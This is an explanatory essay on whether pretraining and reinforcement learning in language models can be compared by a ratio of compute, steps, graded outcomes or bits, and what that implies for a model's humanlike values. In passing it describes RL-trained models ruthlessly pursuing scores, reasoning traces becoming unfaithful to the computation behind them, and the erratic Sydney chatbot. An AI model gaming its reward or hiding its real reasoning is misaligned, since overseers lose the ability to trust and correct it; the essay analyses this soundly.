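# Whether pretraining and reinforcement learning can be compared as a ratio

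## The two stages of training and the argument from their ratio

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge, mostly human-written corpus. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, start out random. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

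Some people who study AI safety treat the balance between the two stages as a clue to what a model is like. They expect roughly humanlike concepts, habits and values if pretraining on human writing shaped the model most, and whatever tendencies earn high scores if RL did. The stages are hard to compare because pretraining builds a model from random weights, while RL alters a model that already has structure, so their contributions may not belong in one ratio.

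### Pretraining

Text enters a model as tokens, short strings (often a word or part of one) from a fixed vocabulary. Pretraining adjusts the weights θ to minimise the loss, which is the model's average surprise at the token that actually came next:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ)

N is the number of tokens in the corpus, and p is the probability the model assigned to token xₜ given the tokens before it. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits per token.

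Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that, under modern ways of setting the initial weights, an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. With 32,768 possible tokens, the loss therefore starts at about 15 bits per token, the base-2 logarithm of 32,768. In their worked example, the slight unevenness adds only 0.0045 bits. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) reports a consistent measurement from a real 125-million-parameter model, whose next-token predictions at its first checkpoint had 98.3% of the maximum possible entropy, meaning they were nearly even. Text sampled from a model in this state is a string of random tokens.

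Pretraining produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any document. To do that well, the network has to learn a great deal about whatever produced the documents, including people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. Continuing the story sensibly takes some model of what each of them believes and wants. The paper calls the characters that a base model can simulate "personas" and argues that later training mostly refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then talk to.

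A model's human prior is the set of humanlike concepts, habits and values it is thought to acquire in this way. There is decent evidence that some of it survives later training. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Marks and colleagues trace such slips to the human characters in the pretraining text. They also cite interpretability research, the study of a network's internal activity, which found that a base model's features mostly carry over to the finished assistant. This evidence is about concepts and manners of speech, so it doesn't establish whether values carry over to the same degree.

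### Reinforcement learning

Before RL, developers usually put the pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of example answers in the desired form. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and then RL as the standard order. The term "post-training" covers everything after pretraining.

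Its objective refers to no corpus at all. RL adjusts the weights to maximise the expected score of the model's own attempts:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)], with each episode τ sampled from the model

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, often thousands of tokens long, and R is its score, which usually arrives once, at the end. The usual way of raising J is a policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives it in several versions, and a simple one changes the weights after each episode in proportion to

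A(τ) Σ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the task, the y's are the tokens the model wrote, and ∇ log p is the direction to move the weights to make a given token more likely. A, the advantage, measures how much better the episode scored than a typical attempt. The update makes every token of the episode more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

RL uses the same gradient term as pretraining, so the two methods differ less than their names suggest. Pretraining raises the probability of tokens that somebody else wrote, always with the same weight. The important differences in RL are that the model writes the tokens itself and that the score determines whether their probability rises or falls, and by how much.

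Scores come from two main sources. In RL from human feedback, a second model trained on people's preferences rates each answer, while in RL from verifiable rewards, a program checks it. The *Apertus 1.5* technical report (2026) describes a checking program that compares mathematical answers with known solutions and runs the model's code against test cases, rewarding the code only if it passes every test. Many preference-training set-ups also penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, but Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models often switch this penalty off.

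RL scores only what the model produces, so its results depend heavily on the model it starts from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes a model being trained to use a search tool. Its queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check in the same way and the reward stayed flat. After brief fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, which gave RL differences in reward to learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows the same dependence in more controlled experiments. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 base model and a favourably fine-tuned version of it both learned the target behaviour, with match rates above 98%, while an unfavourably fine-tuned version failed completely.

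An untrained network would do far worse. If it spreads probability evenly over 32,768 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is 1 in 2¹⁵⁰, so RL on language tasks would almost never have a success to reinforce. In games, however, even random legal moves win often enough to give RL something to reinforce. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started from random weights and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through RL, with no human games to learn from and therefore no human prior.

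### The argument

The inference from the balance of the two stages to a model's values, here called the ratio argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining instils a human prior.
2. By some quantity, RL is small relative to pretraining.
3. A stage's share of that quantity tracks its share of the model's dispositions, meaning its settled tendencies to act in one way or another.
4. So the human prior mostly survives RL.

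Replacing "small" with "large" in the second premise reverses the conclusion, so that the human prior mostly does not survive. People on opposite sides of the debate can therefore use the same argument and disagree only about a number, though they rarely say which number they mean. Compute is the usual choice, but they could also count training steps, graded outcomes, bits of information, or changes in the model's output or weights.

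Much of the argument's appeal comes from its two extremes, where it is plainly right. A model trained with no RL is the base model, with its human prior intact. A model trained with no pretraining, like the Go-playing networks, has no human prior to preserve. But these extremes don't establish that the models in between lie on a smooth path, with the ratio giving their position on it. They are also compatible with a human prior that collapses after a little RL of the wrong kind, or one that survives a vast amount of the right kind.

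Careful writers rely on something like the third premise. Marks and colleagues expect their persona account to be more complete the less a model learns during RL, and they expect a massive scale-up of post-training to make finished models less like their base models. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the company's short summary of the same work, raises the worry that "longer and more intensive post-training" will make AIs less persona-like. But post-training grew substantially during 2025, and the researchers did not find that the persona account became a worse guide to how assistants behave. They describe this as an intuitive impression, so it is weak evidence, but it counts a little against the idea that personas fade in proportion to the amount of post-training.

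### Two opposite conclusions

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in July 2026 that language models are still mostly powered by imitation, which for him includes both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. He thinks RL from verifiable rewards matters too, but far less. He supports this partly with an estimate, in bits, of how little information RL supplies. His more intuitive argument is about the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The score generally doesn't depend on this text, so RL does nothing to keep it readable, and Byrnes would expect the reasoning of a model changed thoroughly by RL to drift towards something like random tokens. Actual reasoning traces can be strange, but they are still recognisably human language.

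He also cites studies in which models without this kind of RL came close to models with it. One found that when the RL-trained model could solve a problem, the model without RL could generally solve it too, given about a thousand tries. Another examined the inside of the networks and concluded that RL mainly trains a model when to use reasoning moves it already has, such as backtracking or rechecking an assumption. Byrnes warns against relying on these results, which come from older, open models, and he mentions a study with the opposite result, in which prolonged RL led to solutions for problems that the base model never solved. The argument from readable reasoning also has a gap because, as one reader replied, a trace can stay intelligible while becoming compressed, incomplete or unfaithful to the computation behind it.

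RL is still important, and Byrnes calls it absurd to suggest that it contributes little. Companies pay for it because it works. In his illustration, RL raises a model's success rate on a task from one in a thousand to nine in ten, which in practice turns a useless tool into a good one.

Byrnes's main claim is about capabilities. He extends it to values with a rule of thumb that building capabilities by RL tends to produce ruthless pursuit of the score, while building them by imitation produces something that behaves within the human range, faults included. His example is Sydney, the erratic Bing chatbot of 2023, which by his account had no RL and misbehaved in a very human way. On this view, more RL leaves less of the human prior, though plenty of that prior still remains at present.

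In 2026 the forum user orthonormal tentatively suggested, inviting correction, that the usual picture is now backwards, and that frontier models are better seen as RL models that happened to start from a text predictor. Developers now run a great deal of RL, some to shape the assistant's character and some to train technical skills that software can grade. The strongest argument for this view is that a pure imitator of human text has no obvious route past the best humans, while a model that learns from scores has no such limit, just as self-play took AlphaGo beyond the human games it started from. If a model's most striking abilities come from a process that does not copy people, its human origins may be a poor guide to what it will do. Someone in the same discussion added that assistants from different companies have noticeably different personas, which is hard to explain if post-training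 has little effect.

Orthonormal and Byrnes disagree little about the facts. Orthonormal grants that starting from a text predictor is key, because it supplies the concepts that RL then uses, and Byrnes grants that RL makes an enormous practical difference. A reader could accept nearly everything both say about how training works and still not know which stage is "bigger". Byrnes ranks the stages by how much of the finished model's structure each accounts for, while Orthonormal ranks them by what increasingly sets the finished model apart from a text predictor.

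### Three complaints about the ratio

Readers of Byrnes's post questioned whether any such ranking bears on safety. What people care about, one of them wrote, is "a series of qualitative properties the models might and might not have", and these are "not at all reducible" to metrics of the kind Byrnes had offered. The same training history, this reader thought, might yield a ruthless optimiser with some leftover human habits, or an eager humanlike character with some ruthless instincts it would disown on reflection. Another reader objected to the division of credit itself: "the way that imitative learning and RLVR interact probably matters more" than an analysis that assigns the credit to one side or the other would suggest. (RLVR is RL from verifiable rewards.)

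These objections, and others like them, tend to run together three complaints that need different answers.

**The ratio is undefined.** A ratio needs the same quantity on both sides, and some candidates may not supply one. For example, a graded guess at a single token and a score for a ten-thousand-token episode are both "outcomes" only in a loose sense. The third premise's "share of the model's dispositions" has the same problem. Contributions can be divided into shares only if they add together, and here the effect of one stage depends on the other. In the search-tool case, RL achieved nothing until fine-tuning had prepared the model for it, so no fixed percentage of the eventual skill belongs to RL.

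The ratio is arbitrary because, even if it is well defined, it changes with conventions that have nothing to do with the model. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens starts at 15 bits per token, while an untrained model with a vocabulary of 8,192 starts at 13. Measuring bits per byte of text doesn't solve this, since Schaeffer and Koyejo find that untrained models with different vocabularies still get different scores per byte. The ratio also depends on how training is classified. If one company trains a model by RL and another fine-tunes its own model on the resulting transcripts, Byrnes would count the second company's training as RL, though in form it is imitation. Someone who counted it as imitation would get a different ratio for the same model.

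Even a well-defined ratio that nobody could adjust by convention might be irrelevant to a model's values. One of Byrnes's readers observed that pretraining stores a vast number of facts that have no bearing on alignment, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, while a model's goals might take very little information to specify and matter far more. Byrnes answered that pretraining also supplies goal-like patterns, since a base model will readily continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. Both points can be true, and neither settles how much each stage contributes to a model's conduct in a new situation. Finding that out requires varying the training and observing what the model then does.

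## What a meaningful ratio requires, tested on compute, steps and graded outcomes

Measurement theory has a standard account of when a ratio between two numbers is meaningful. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the conversions they allow. Converting metres to feet only requires multiplying by a constant, so ratios between lengths stay the same. A 6-metre plank is three times as long as a 2-metre plank in either unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit each put zero at a different conventional point, so converting between them means adding a number as well as multiplying, which changes the ratios. The ratio of 20 °C to 10 °C is 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. The Kelvin scale starts from the lowest possible temperature, so the ratio it gives for these two temperatures, 1.04, is meaningful.

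In *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky asked what things must be like before such numbers can describe them. Length is again the model case. A person can compare two rods by putting them side by side, and combine them by laying them end to end. If these operations obey a few axioms, there is a measure m for which

m(a joined to b) = m(a) + m(b)

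and every other measure that works is m multiplied by a positive constant. Ratios then come out the same in any unit. The joined rods also have the same length whichever comes first, which is not a safe assumption about the effects of training stages.

These ideas give three tests for a ratio between pretraining and RL. The use people make of the ratio adds the last one:

1. Both numbers count the same thing, in the same unit.
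2. Zero means that there is none of it.
3. The amounts for the two stages add up to the amount for the whole run.
4. The quantity bears on the conclusion, which in this case concerns the model's values.

A ratio can meet every requirement of measurement theory and still be irrelevant to the question at hand. For example, the ratio of two job applicants' heights is well defined but a poor way to choose between them.

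### An example run

The tests are easier to apply to a case with numbers, so here is an imaginary training run with round figures.

The model has 10¹¹ parameters (individual weights). Pretraining covers 2×10¹³ tokens in 10⁶ steps, where each step updates the weights once. RL then covers 4×10⁸ episodes of 10⁴ tokens each in 4×10⁴ steps. Each pretraining step therefore processes 20 million tokens, and each RL step processes 10,000 episodes, or 100 million tokens.

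Compute can be estimated with a rule of thumb. For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a forward pass takes 2 FLOPs (floating-point operations) per parameter. Learning from the token also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about 4 more. Pretraining therefore takes 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the same proportion, with a training token taking about three times as much compute as one the model reads or writes in use. In RL, the model first writes the episode, which takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, and then learns from it, which takes another 6, for a total of 8.

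Pretraining: 6 × 10¹¹ × 2×10¹³ = 1.2×10²⁵ FLOPs

RL: 8 × 10¹¹ × 4×10¹² = 3.2×10²⁴ FLOPs

The remaining rows of the table can be filled in just by counting. A graded outcome is anything that training scores separately, which means each next-token prediction in pretraining and each whole episode in RL.

| Quantity | Pretraining | RL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 1.2×10²⁵ | 3.2×10²⁴ | 3.75 to 1 |
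| Tokens | 2×10¹³ | 4×10¹² | 5 to 1 |
| Steps | 10⁶ | 4×10⁴ | 25 to 1 |
| Graded outcomes | 2×10¹³ | 4×10⁸ | 50,000 to 1 |

All four rows describe the same run, but people could cite them accurately to support opposite views of how much RL changed the model. Someone could argue that RL transformed it because RL took 21% of the compute, or that RL barely changed it because RL supplied only about one in 50,000 graded outcomes.

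### Compute

FLOPs pass the three tests of measurement. A multiplication is the same operation in pretraining and reinforcement learning, zero FLOPs means no computation, and the FLOPs from the two stages add up to 1.52×10²⁵. Switching to a larger unit does not change the ratio of 3.75.

The ratio is well defined as long as anyone quoting it says which operations they counted. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists overhead in large-scale RL that smaller runs don't reveal. Where no program can check an answer, developers use language models as graders. They may also monitor the model's written reasoning. OpenAI said in August 2026 that this adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If a grader as large as the model read every RL token in the example run, RL would take 10 FLOPs per parameter per token and the ratio would fall to 3 to 1. Counting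 only the compute for learning from the tokens, not for generating them, gives 5 to 1. The rule of thumb also leaves out part of the compute for attention, the mechanism by which a network uses earlier tokens. That compute grows with the length of the text, so the rule understates RL compute on very long episodes.

Chip time is a different quantity from FLOPs, and outsiders often have to work from it or from spending. In its study of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the research group Epoch AI assumed that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5–20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the example run's ratio of 3.75 to 1 in FLOPs becomes about 1.9 to 1 in chip time. At the extremes, pretraining could take 5 times as much chip time as RL, or RL nearly twice as much as pretraining. Number formats also affect chip time, but a plain count of operations treats them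 alike. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, noted in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Nvidia's Rubin chips do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, compared with twice as fast on older chips.

The serious problem with FLOPs is that they measure the computation used in training, not its effect on the model. Suppose that every attempt in the example run earns the same score, as happened to the model whose search queries were all malformed. No attempt is then better than a typical one, so every advantage is zero and the update rule leaves the base model's weights unchanged. RL has still used 3.2×10²⁴ FLOPs, and the ratio is still 3.75 to 1. The ratio would also be the same whether the developer spent those FLOPs rewarding candid answers or rewarding flattery, even though the resulting models would differ.

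Compute doesn't reliably predict even capability, which is easier to measure than values. Epoch AI observes that training techniques differ in how much capability they yield per unit of compute, and gives reasoning training, which usually includes RL, as its main example. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms.

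FLOPs are a reasonable way to compare shorter and longer runs of the same RL training. If a developer keeps the tasks, the scoring and the starting model fixed, and the training is working, more compute usually means more change of the same kind. The ratio argument compares two different kinds of training, pretraining and RL. It works only if a FLOP of each shapes a model's values about as much, and nothing in the definition of a FLOP supports that assumption.

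### Tokens and steps

Tokens are much like FLOPs as a unit for the ratio. Both stages use the same vocabulary, so changing it alters both counts, and the ratio changes only if the new vocabulary compresses web pages and RL episodes differently. But when a model uses tools, many of the tokens in an episode are web pages or error messages that it reads. Developers usually leave these out of the update, since the model didn't write them. The RL total could include them or not, and for episodes made up mostly of tool output, that choice could change the ratio severalfold.

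Steps are worse, because developers choose how much data goes into each one. If the team behind the example run had doubled the pretraining batch to 40 million tokens, it would have covered the same corpus in 500,000 steps, and the ratio would have halved to 12.5 to 1. Within limits, a team can do this, adjust the learning rate (the setting that determines how far each update moves the weights) and end up with a very similar model. In RL, developers often make several updates from one batch of episodes. With four updates per batch, the example run would have 160,000 RL steps instead of 40,000. Together, the two changes would reduce the ratio from 25 to 1 to about 3 to 1, with the same pretraining text and the same number of episodes.

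Steps have a true zero and their counts can be added, but a ratio of pretraining steps to reinforcement learning steps isn't meaningful because the two kinds of step are not alike. If two people each walk a mile, one with long strides and the other with short ones, the ratio of their stride counts doesn't compare the distances they walked. Multiplying each step by its learning rate gives only a rough stand-in for the change in the weights, which is better measured directly.

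### Graded outcomes

The largest ratio in the table comes from counting how often the model is scored during training. One reader proposed a similar count in reply to orthonormal, the forum user who suggested seeing frontier models as RL models that started from a text predictor. The reader argued that every forward pass (one run of the network) produces something to score in pretraining, while RL gives a score only after many passes, perhaps 1,000 for a common task. By this reasoning, RL would need to make up 99.9% of training (1,000/1,001), not just over 50%, to do as much "mind-shaping" as pretraining.

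The same reader conceded that, "for various reasons", this overstates how high RL's share would have to be. They offered it as a reference point, and as a sign that pretraining matters more than compute comparisons suggest. One person who replied thought the gap was even wider, because pretraining yields a score for every token in the text at once. Another pointed out that the gradient applies RL's single score to every token in the episode, so counting scores may exaggerate how little the model learns from each attempt.

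Taken literally, the standard would require 2×10¹⁷ tokens of RL in the example run, because matching pretraining's 2×10¹³ graded outcomes would need that many episodes of 10,000 tokens each. This would take 1.6×10²⁹ FLOPs, about 13,000 times as many as the run's pretraining. The count is therefore not much use for finding out whether RL has become the main influence on a model, since it rules that out for any model of this kind that a developer could afford to train, however the model behaves.

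It also fails the requirement that both numbers count the same thing, since a grade on one token and a grade on a whole attempt can carry very different amounts of information. Even within RL, the count depends on how the developer scores attempts. The Apertus 1.5 checker rewards code only if it passes every test, which makes one outcome per episode. Another developer might give separate credit for each of twenty tests. If each test then counts as an outcome, the example run's ratio falls from 50,000:1 to 2,500:1.

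Episode length has an even larger effect. Lambert reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million attempts from one day of a production run. The median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction-following tasks and 93 minutes, with 249 turns, for software engineering. Lambert thinks attempts lasting an hour or more probably run to millions of tokens. If the example run spent its 4×10¹² RL tokens on episodes of a million tokens each, it would have only 4 million episodes, and the ratio would become 5 million to 1. RL would shrink a hundredfold by this measure, although its token count and, by the rule of thumb, its compute would stay the same. That is a poor reason to think longer tasks leave a hundred times as much of the human prior in place.

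The count of graded outcomes reflects the sparsity of scores in RL. But sparsity describes how the model learns, which is separate from how far the feedback moves the model and in what direction.

### How much compute developers spend on RL

Compute is the only count in the table that anyone has put much effort into estimating for real models. The evidence is still thin because leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret from competitors.

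Laboratories have fairly clearly shifted their effort towards RL. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, wrote that they were generally spending little on RL compared with pretraining. By January 2026 it described them as intensely focused on scaling up RL. It reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and attributed 18 months of improvement to post-training and RL alone. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less total training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on post-training and could not at that point readily scale it up to GPT-4.5's level of compute.

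In a talk in November 2026, Lambert showed other SemiAnalysis figures, on the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic. Pretraining's share falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for post-training and RL rises from 5% to 55%. Pretraining thus goes from leading by about 13 to 1 to trailing by nearly 8 to 1. Anyone who based the ratio argument on compute would have had to reverse their conclusion within three years.

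However, these figures don't give the ratio for any particular model. The later quarters are estimates, and the category includes supervised fine-tuning and other post-training as well as RL. The figures also describe what two companies did in a given quarter, so a company that spends a quarter running RL on an old base model has a pretraining share of zero for that quarter, even though every model it releases has had a full pretraining run. OpenAI's long reliance on GPT-4o shows that this can matter. Much of the compute probably went to experiments rather than released models. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for only a small part of research and development compute at MiniMax and Z.ai. If the shares refer to chip time, RL's lower efficiency also inflates its share. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's assumed ranges, 8 to 1 in chip time is about 4 to 1 in FLOPs.

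The available figures for individual models mainly concern those of Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains models for it. The digital agency Digital Applied reports that Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold for its Composer 1.5 model, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Digital Applied (2026) cites an estimate by the education company DataCamp that about 85% of the compute went into Cursor's own post-training. Cursor confirms that it built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, but the 85% figure is a third party's estimate.

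It isn't clear that all of the 85% is RL, either. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Cursor first gave Kimi K2.5 further pretraining on a large dataset of code, then applied RL. Cursor may count everything after Moonshot's release as post-training, even though part of it was ordinary next-token prediction. Any RL that Moonshot did before releasing the model would fall outside the 85%.

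Anthropic has disclosed an upper bound on total training compute for most of its 2026 models, but not the split between pretraining and RL. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, some of them considerably fewer. backslashN reports a clarification that this figure includes post-training and RL, so it is compatible with an RL share of either 10% or 90%.

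Some estimates rest on weaker evidence. Byrnes first wrote that RL's share might be above 50%, because he vaguely remembered hearing it. He changed the figure to 20% after a reader mentioned that an AI model had guessed roughly that, but he still says it could be over half. The public evidence is consistent with an RL share anywhere from a fifth to well over half for a frontier model in late 2026, and recent estimates point to the upper part of that range.

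### Which training counts as RL

Even with better disclosure, the ratio would still depend on how people classify training as pretraining or reinforcement learning, and much modern training fits neither textbook description.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one example. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one in each pair. Training then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. DPO resembles imitation because the model learns from a fixed set of texts and need not write anything during training. It also resembles RL, because it makes bad answers less likely as well as good ones more likely, and its mathematical target is the same as that of RL with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Byrnes, following the researcher Arthur Conmy, judges that DPO usually has more in common with imitation. Lambert groups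 it with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, as another way of optimising a model on scored answers.

Lambert's diagram also includes rejection sampling, which is even harder to classify. The model writes many answers, a scorer picks out the good ones, and the model trains on those by next-token prediction. In the policy-gradient formula, this amounts to setting the advantage to 1 for the answers kept and 0 for the rest, so the same update can be described as either next-token prediction or RL. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, went through fine-tuning on reasoning examples, then RL, then fine-tuning by rejection sampling, then RL again. The same model would therefore have a different ratio if the rejection-sampling stage were counted on the other side.

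Byrnes counts imitating another model's RL outputs as RL. This raises a larger problem, because such imitation is now part of how developers build their own best models. In the 2026 recipe that Lambert describes, a developer first uses RL to train several teacher models, each specialized in one domain. A single student model then learns from all of them through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and the developer uses the teachers' token probabilities to correct the student. Lambert names DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those made this way.

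Suppose that the example run's 4×10⁸ episodes all went into training teachers, and that the final model then learned from them over 4×10¹¹ tokens of its own writing. On a strict count, the final model has had no RL, because it took part in no scored episodes. Under Byrnes's rule, it inherits the teachers' 4×10⁸ episodes. If each token that a teacher corrects counts as a graded outcome, the final model has had 4×10¹¹ of them, and pretraining's lead drops from 50,000:1 to 50:1. Byrnes's rule is sensible for his purposes, but it is hard to limit. Web pages now include a lot of text by RL-trained assistants, so applying the rule strictly would reclassify some pretraining as RL.

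Some researchers have also moved rewards into pretraining directly. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, had a model write a short piece of reasoning before predicting the next token of an ordinary document. The reward for a piece of reasoning c is the improvement it brings:

r(c) = log p(xₜ | earlier tokens, c) − log p̄(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Here p̄ comes from a slightly out-of-date average of the same model, which predicts without any reasoning. The reward is positive if the reasoning made the actual next token more likely. The model writes several pieces of reasoning at the same point in the document, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. There is no separate next-token loss, so the method is RL by any formal definition. Yet it runs on ordinary pretraining text, needs no answer-checking program, and rewards the model for predicting what the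 document's author wrote.

This kind of training also makes the ratio depend on whether one counts FLOPs or tokens of text, which look interchangeable in the example run. Generating the reasoning takes a lot of compute, so when Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave ordinary pretraining the same number of FLOPs as their method, ordinary pretraining processed 35 times as much data. The method's size relative to ordinary pretraining therefore differs by a factor of 35 between the two counts. The reward-based method still produced the better model. The ratio also depends on how this training is classified. If it used a tenth of the example run's pretraining compute, counting it as RL would change the ratio from 3.75 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1.

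Byrnes says the right classification of such cases depends on what one is trying to find out, and his own interests include whether a model's behaviour stays within the human range. That is a reasonable way to sort training methods, but it creates a problem for the ratio argument. To classify distillation or reward-based pretraining, one must already have a view on whether it preserves or erodes humanlike behaviour, which is what the ratio was supposed to show.

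## Information: bits supplied, bits stored and bits of selection

Counts of operations, steps or scores don't measure what the model learned from them. Information theory measures this in bits, which apply equally to a web page and a pass-or-fail grade. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Byrnes estimates that RL might use half of a model's training compute but supply only 0.01% of the information.

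People who compare pretraining and reinforcement learning in bits can mean three quantities. Bits supplied measure the information in the training signal, whether or not the model retains any of it. Bits stored measure the length of the shortest description of what ended up in the weights. Bits of selection are the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which training raised the probability of a chosen outcome. The three can differ by many orders of magnitude for a single training run.

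### Bits supplied by the training signal

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a token to which a model gave a probability of 1 in 8 supplies 3 bits. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applies this measure to pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary the size of GPT-4's takes about 16 bits. The figure falls to about 11 once a model has learned how common each token is, and Ord puts it at about 3 for most of pretraining.

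A pass-or-fail grade supplies at most 1 bit. If a fraction p of attempts pass, the average is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result carries at most 1 bit of information on average, when half the attempts pass. The average falls to 0.47 bits when one in ten passes and 0.01 bits when one in a thousand does, because the result is then easier to predict.

John Schulman derives a similar limit for policy gradients in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company. The update after an episode is the advantage A multiplied by a direction in weight space. The direction depends only on the tokens the model wrote, so a person could calculate it without knowing what the grader rewards. Anything the update reveals about the unknown reward function R must therefore come through A:

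I(update; R given the history) ≤ H(A)

I is mutual information, the number of bits one thing supplies about another, and H is entropy, the average information in an uncertain quantity. If A can take B different values, H(A) is at most log₂ B, regardless of model size or episode length. Schulman limits the claim to policy gradients. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict its surroundings might learn much more from the same episode.

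In the example run, pretraining supplies 3 × 2×10¹³ = 6×10¹³ bits and RL at most 4×10⁸, a ratio of 150,000 to 1. With Schulman's estimate of about 1 bit per pretraining token, the ratio is 50,000 to 1. If only a tenth of the attempts pass, Ord's figure gives 320,000 to 1. A developer who gave partial credit as a 32-bit number could in principle bring the ratio below 5,000 to 1, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of those bits.

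As Ord stresses, all of these numbers are upper limits on what the model could learn, and it may learn far less. The bits also differ in content, because pretraining bits describe text, down to the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, while RL bits describe which attempts the grader approved.

A model can't store everything pretraining supplies. Schulman cites earlier research that used synthetic data with a known information content to estimate that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the example run's 10¹¹ parameters can hold 2×10¹¹ bits, or about 1 in 300 of the bits that pretraining supplied. The 4×10⁸ bits from RL would all fit. If the model kept all of them and filled the rest of its capacity from pretraining, the ratio of pretraining bits to RL bits stored would be about 500 to 1.

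### Bits stored in the weights

The standard measure of stored information is Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(y given x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it receives x as input. Here x and y can be the weights of the base model and of the final model. A chain rule connects them:

K(base, final) = K(base) + K(final given base), up to small terms

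Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) set out this rule and its counterpart for entropy in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. The rule gives about as well-formed a ratio as one could hope for. Both terms are program lengths in bits, the second is close to zero if RL changed nothing, and the two add up to the total. However, the total describes the base and final models together, so a description of the final model alone could be shorter if RL overwrote something in the base model.

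The trouble is that the same total also splits another way:

K(base, final) = K(final) + K(base given final)

Nothing in the mathematics favours one split over the other. The consequences for sharing credit are easier to see with mutual information, which has a matching rule. Let W be the final weights, P the pretraining data and R the feedback from RL. Then

I(W; P, R) = I(W; P) + I(W; R given P)

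and also

I(W; P, R) = I(W; R) + I(W; P given R)

Suppose both stages would teach a model the same one-bit habit, such as replying in the user's language, and their data always agree about it. Whichever stage comes first in the formula is then assigned the whole bit, and the other is assigned nothing because it adds no new information.

The opposite can happen when the stages work in combination. Suppose pretraining is equally likely to leave a model using the word "sir" sincerely or sarcastically, and RL is then equally likely to reward or penalise the word. The model ends up sincere if RL rewards a sincere "sir" or penalises a sarcastic one. Knowing what happened in only one stage gives no clue to the result, but knowing both determines it. The formula then assigns the whole bit to whichever stage comes second.

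The split between pretraining and RL depends on which stage is counted first. Counting pretraining first is natural because it happens first, but then anything that both stages would have taught separately counts toward pretraining, and anything that required the two together counts toward RL. K(final given base) does measure something, the length of the extra instructions needed to turn one particular base model into the final one, but that isn't RL's share of what the final model can do.

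### An update of 26 bytes

Those extra instructions can be remarkably short. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7.6 billion parameters that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. They froze all its weights and trained only a short list of new numbers, v₁ to vᵤ, which changed each weight matrix W to

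W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

A standard factorisation of W gives its dominant directions, U and V, and their strengths, Σ. The P's are fixed random matrices. Training can therefore only adjust how the network combines directions already prominent in it. Morris and colleagues made many matrices share the same numbers, which reduced the whole update to 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 26 bytes.

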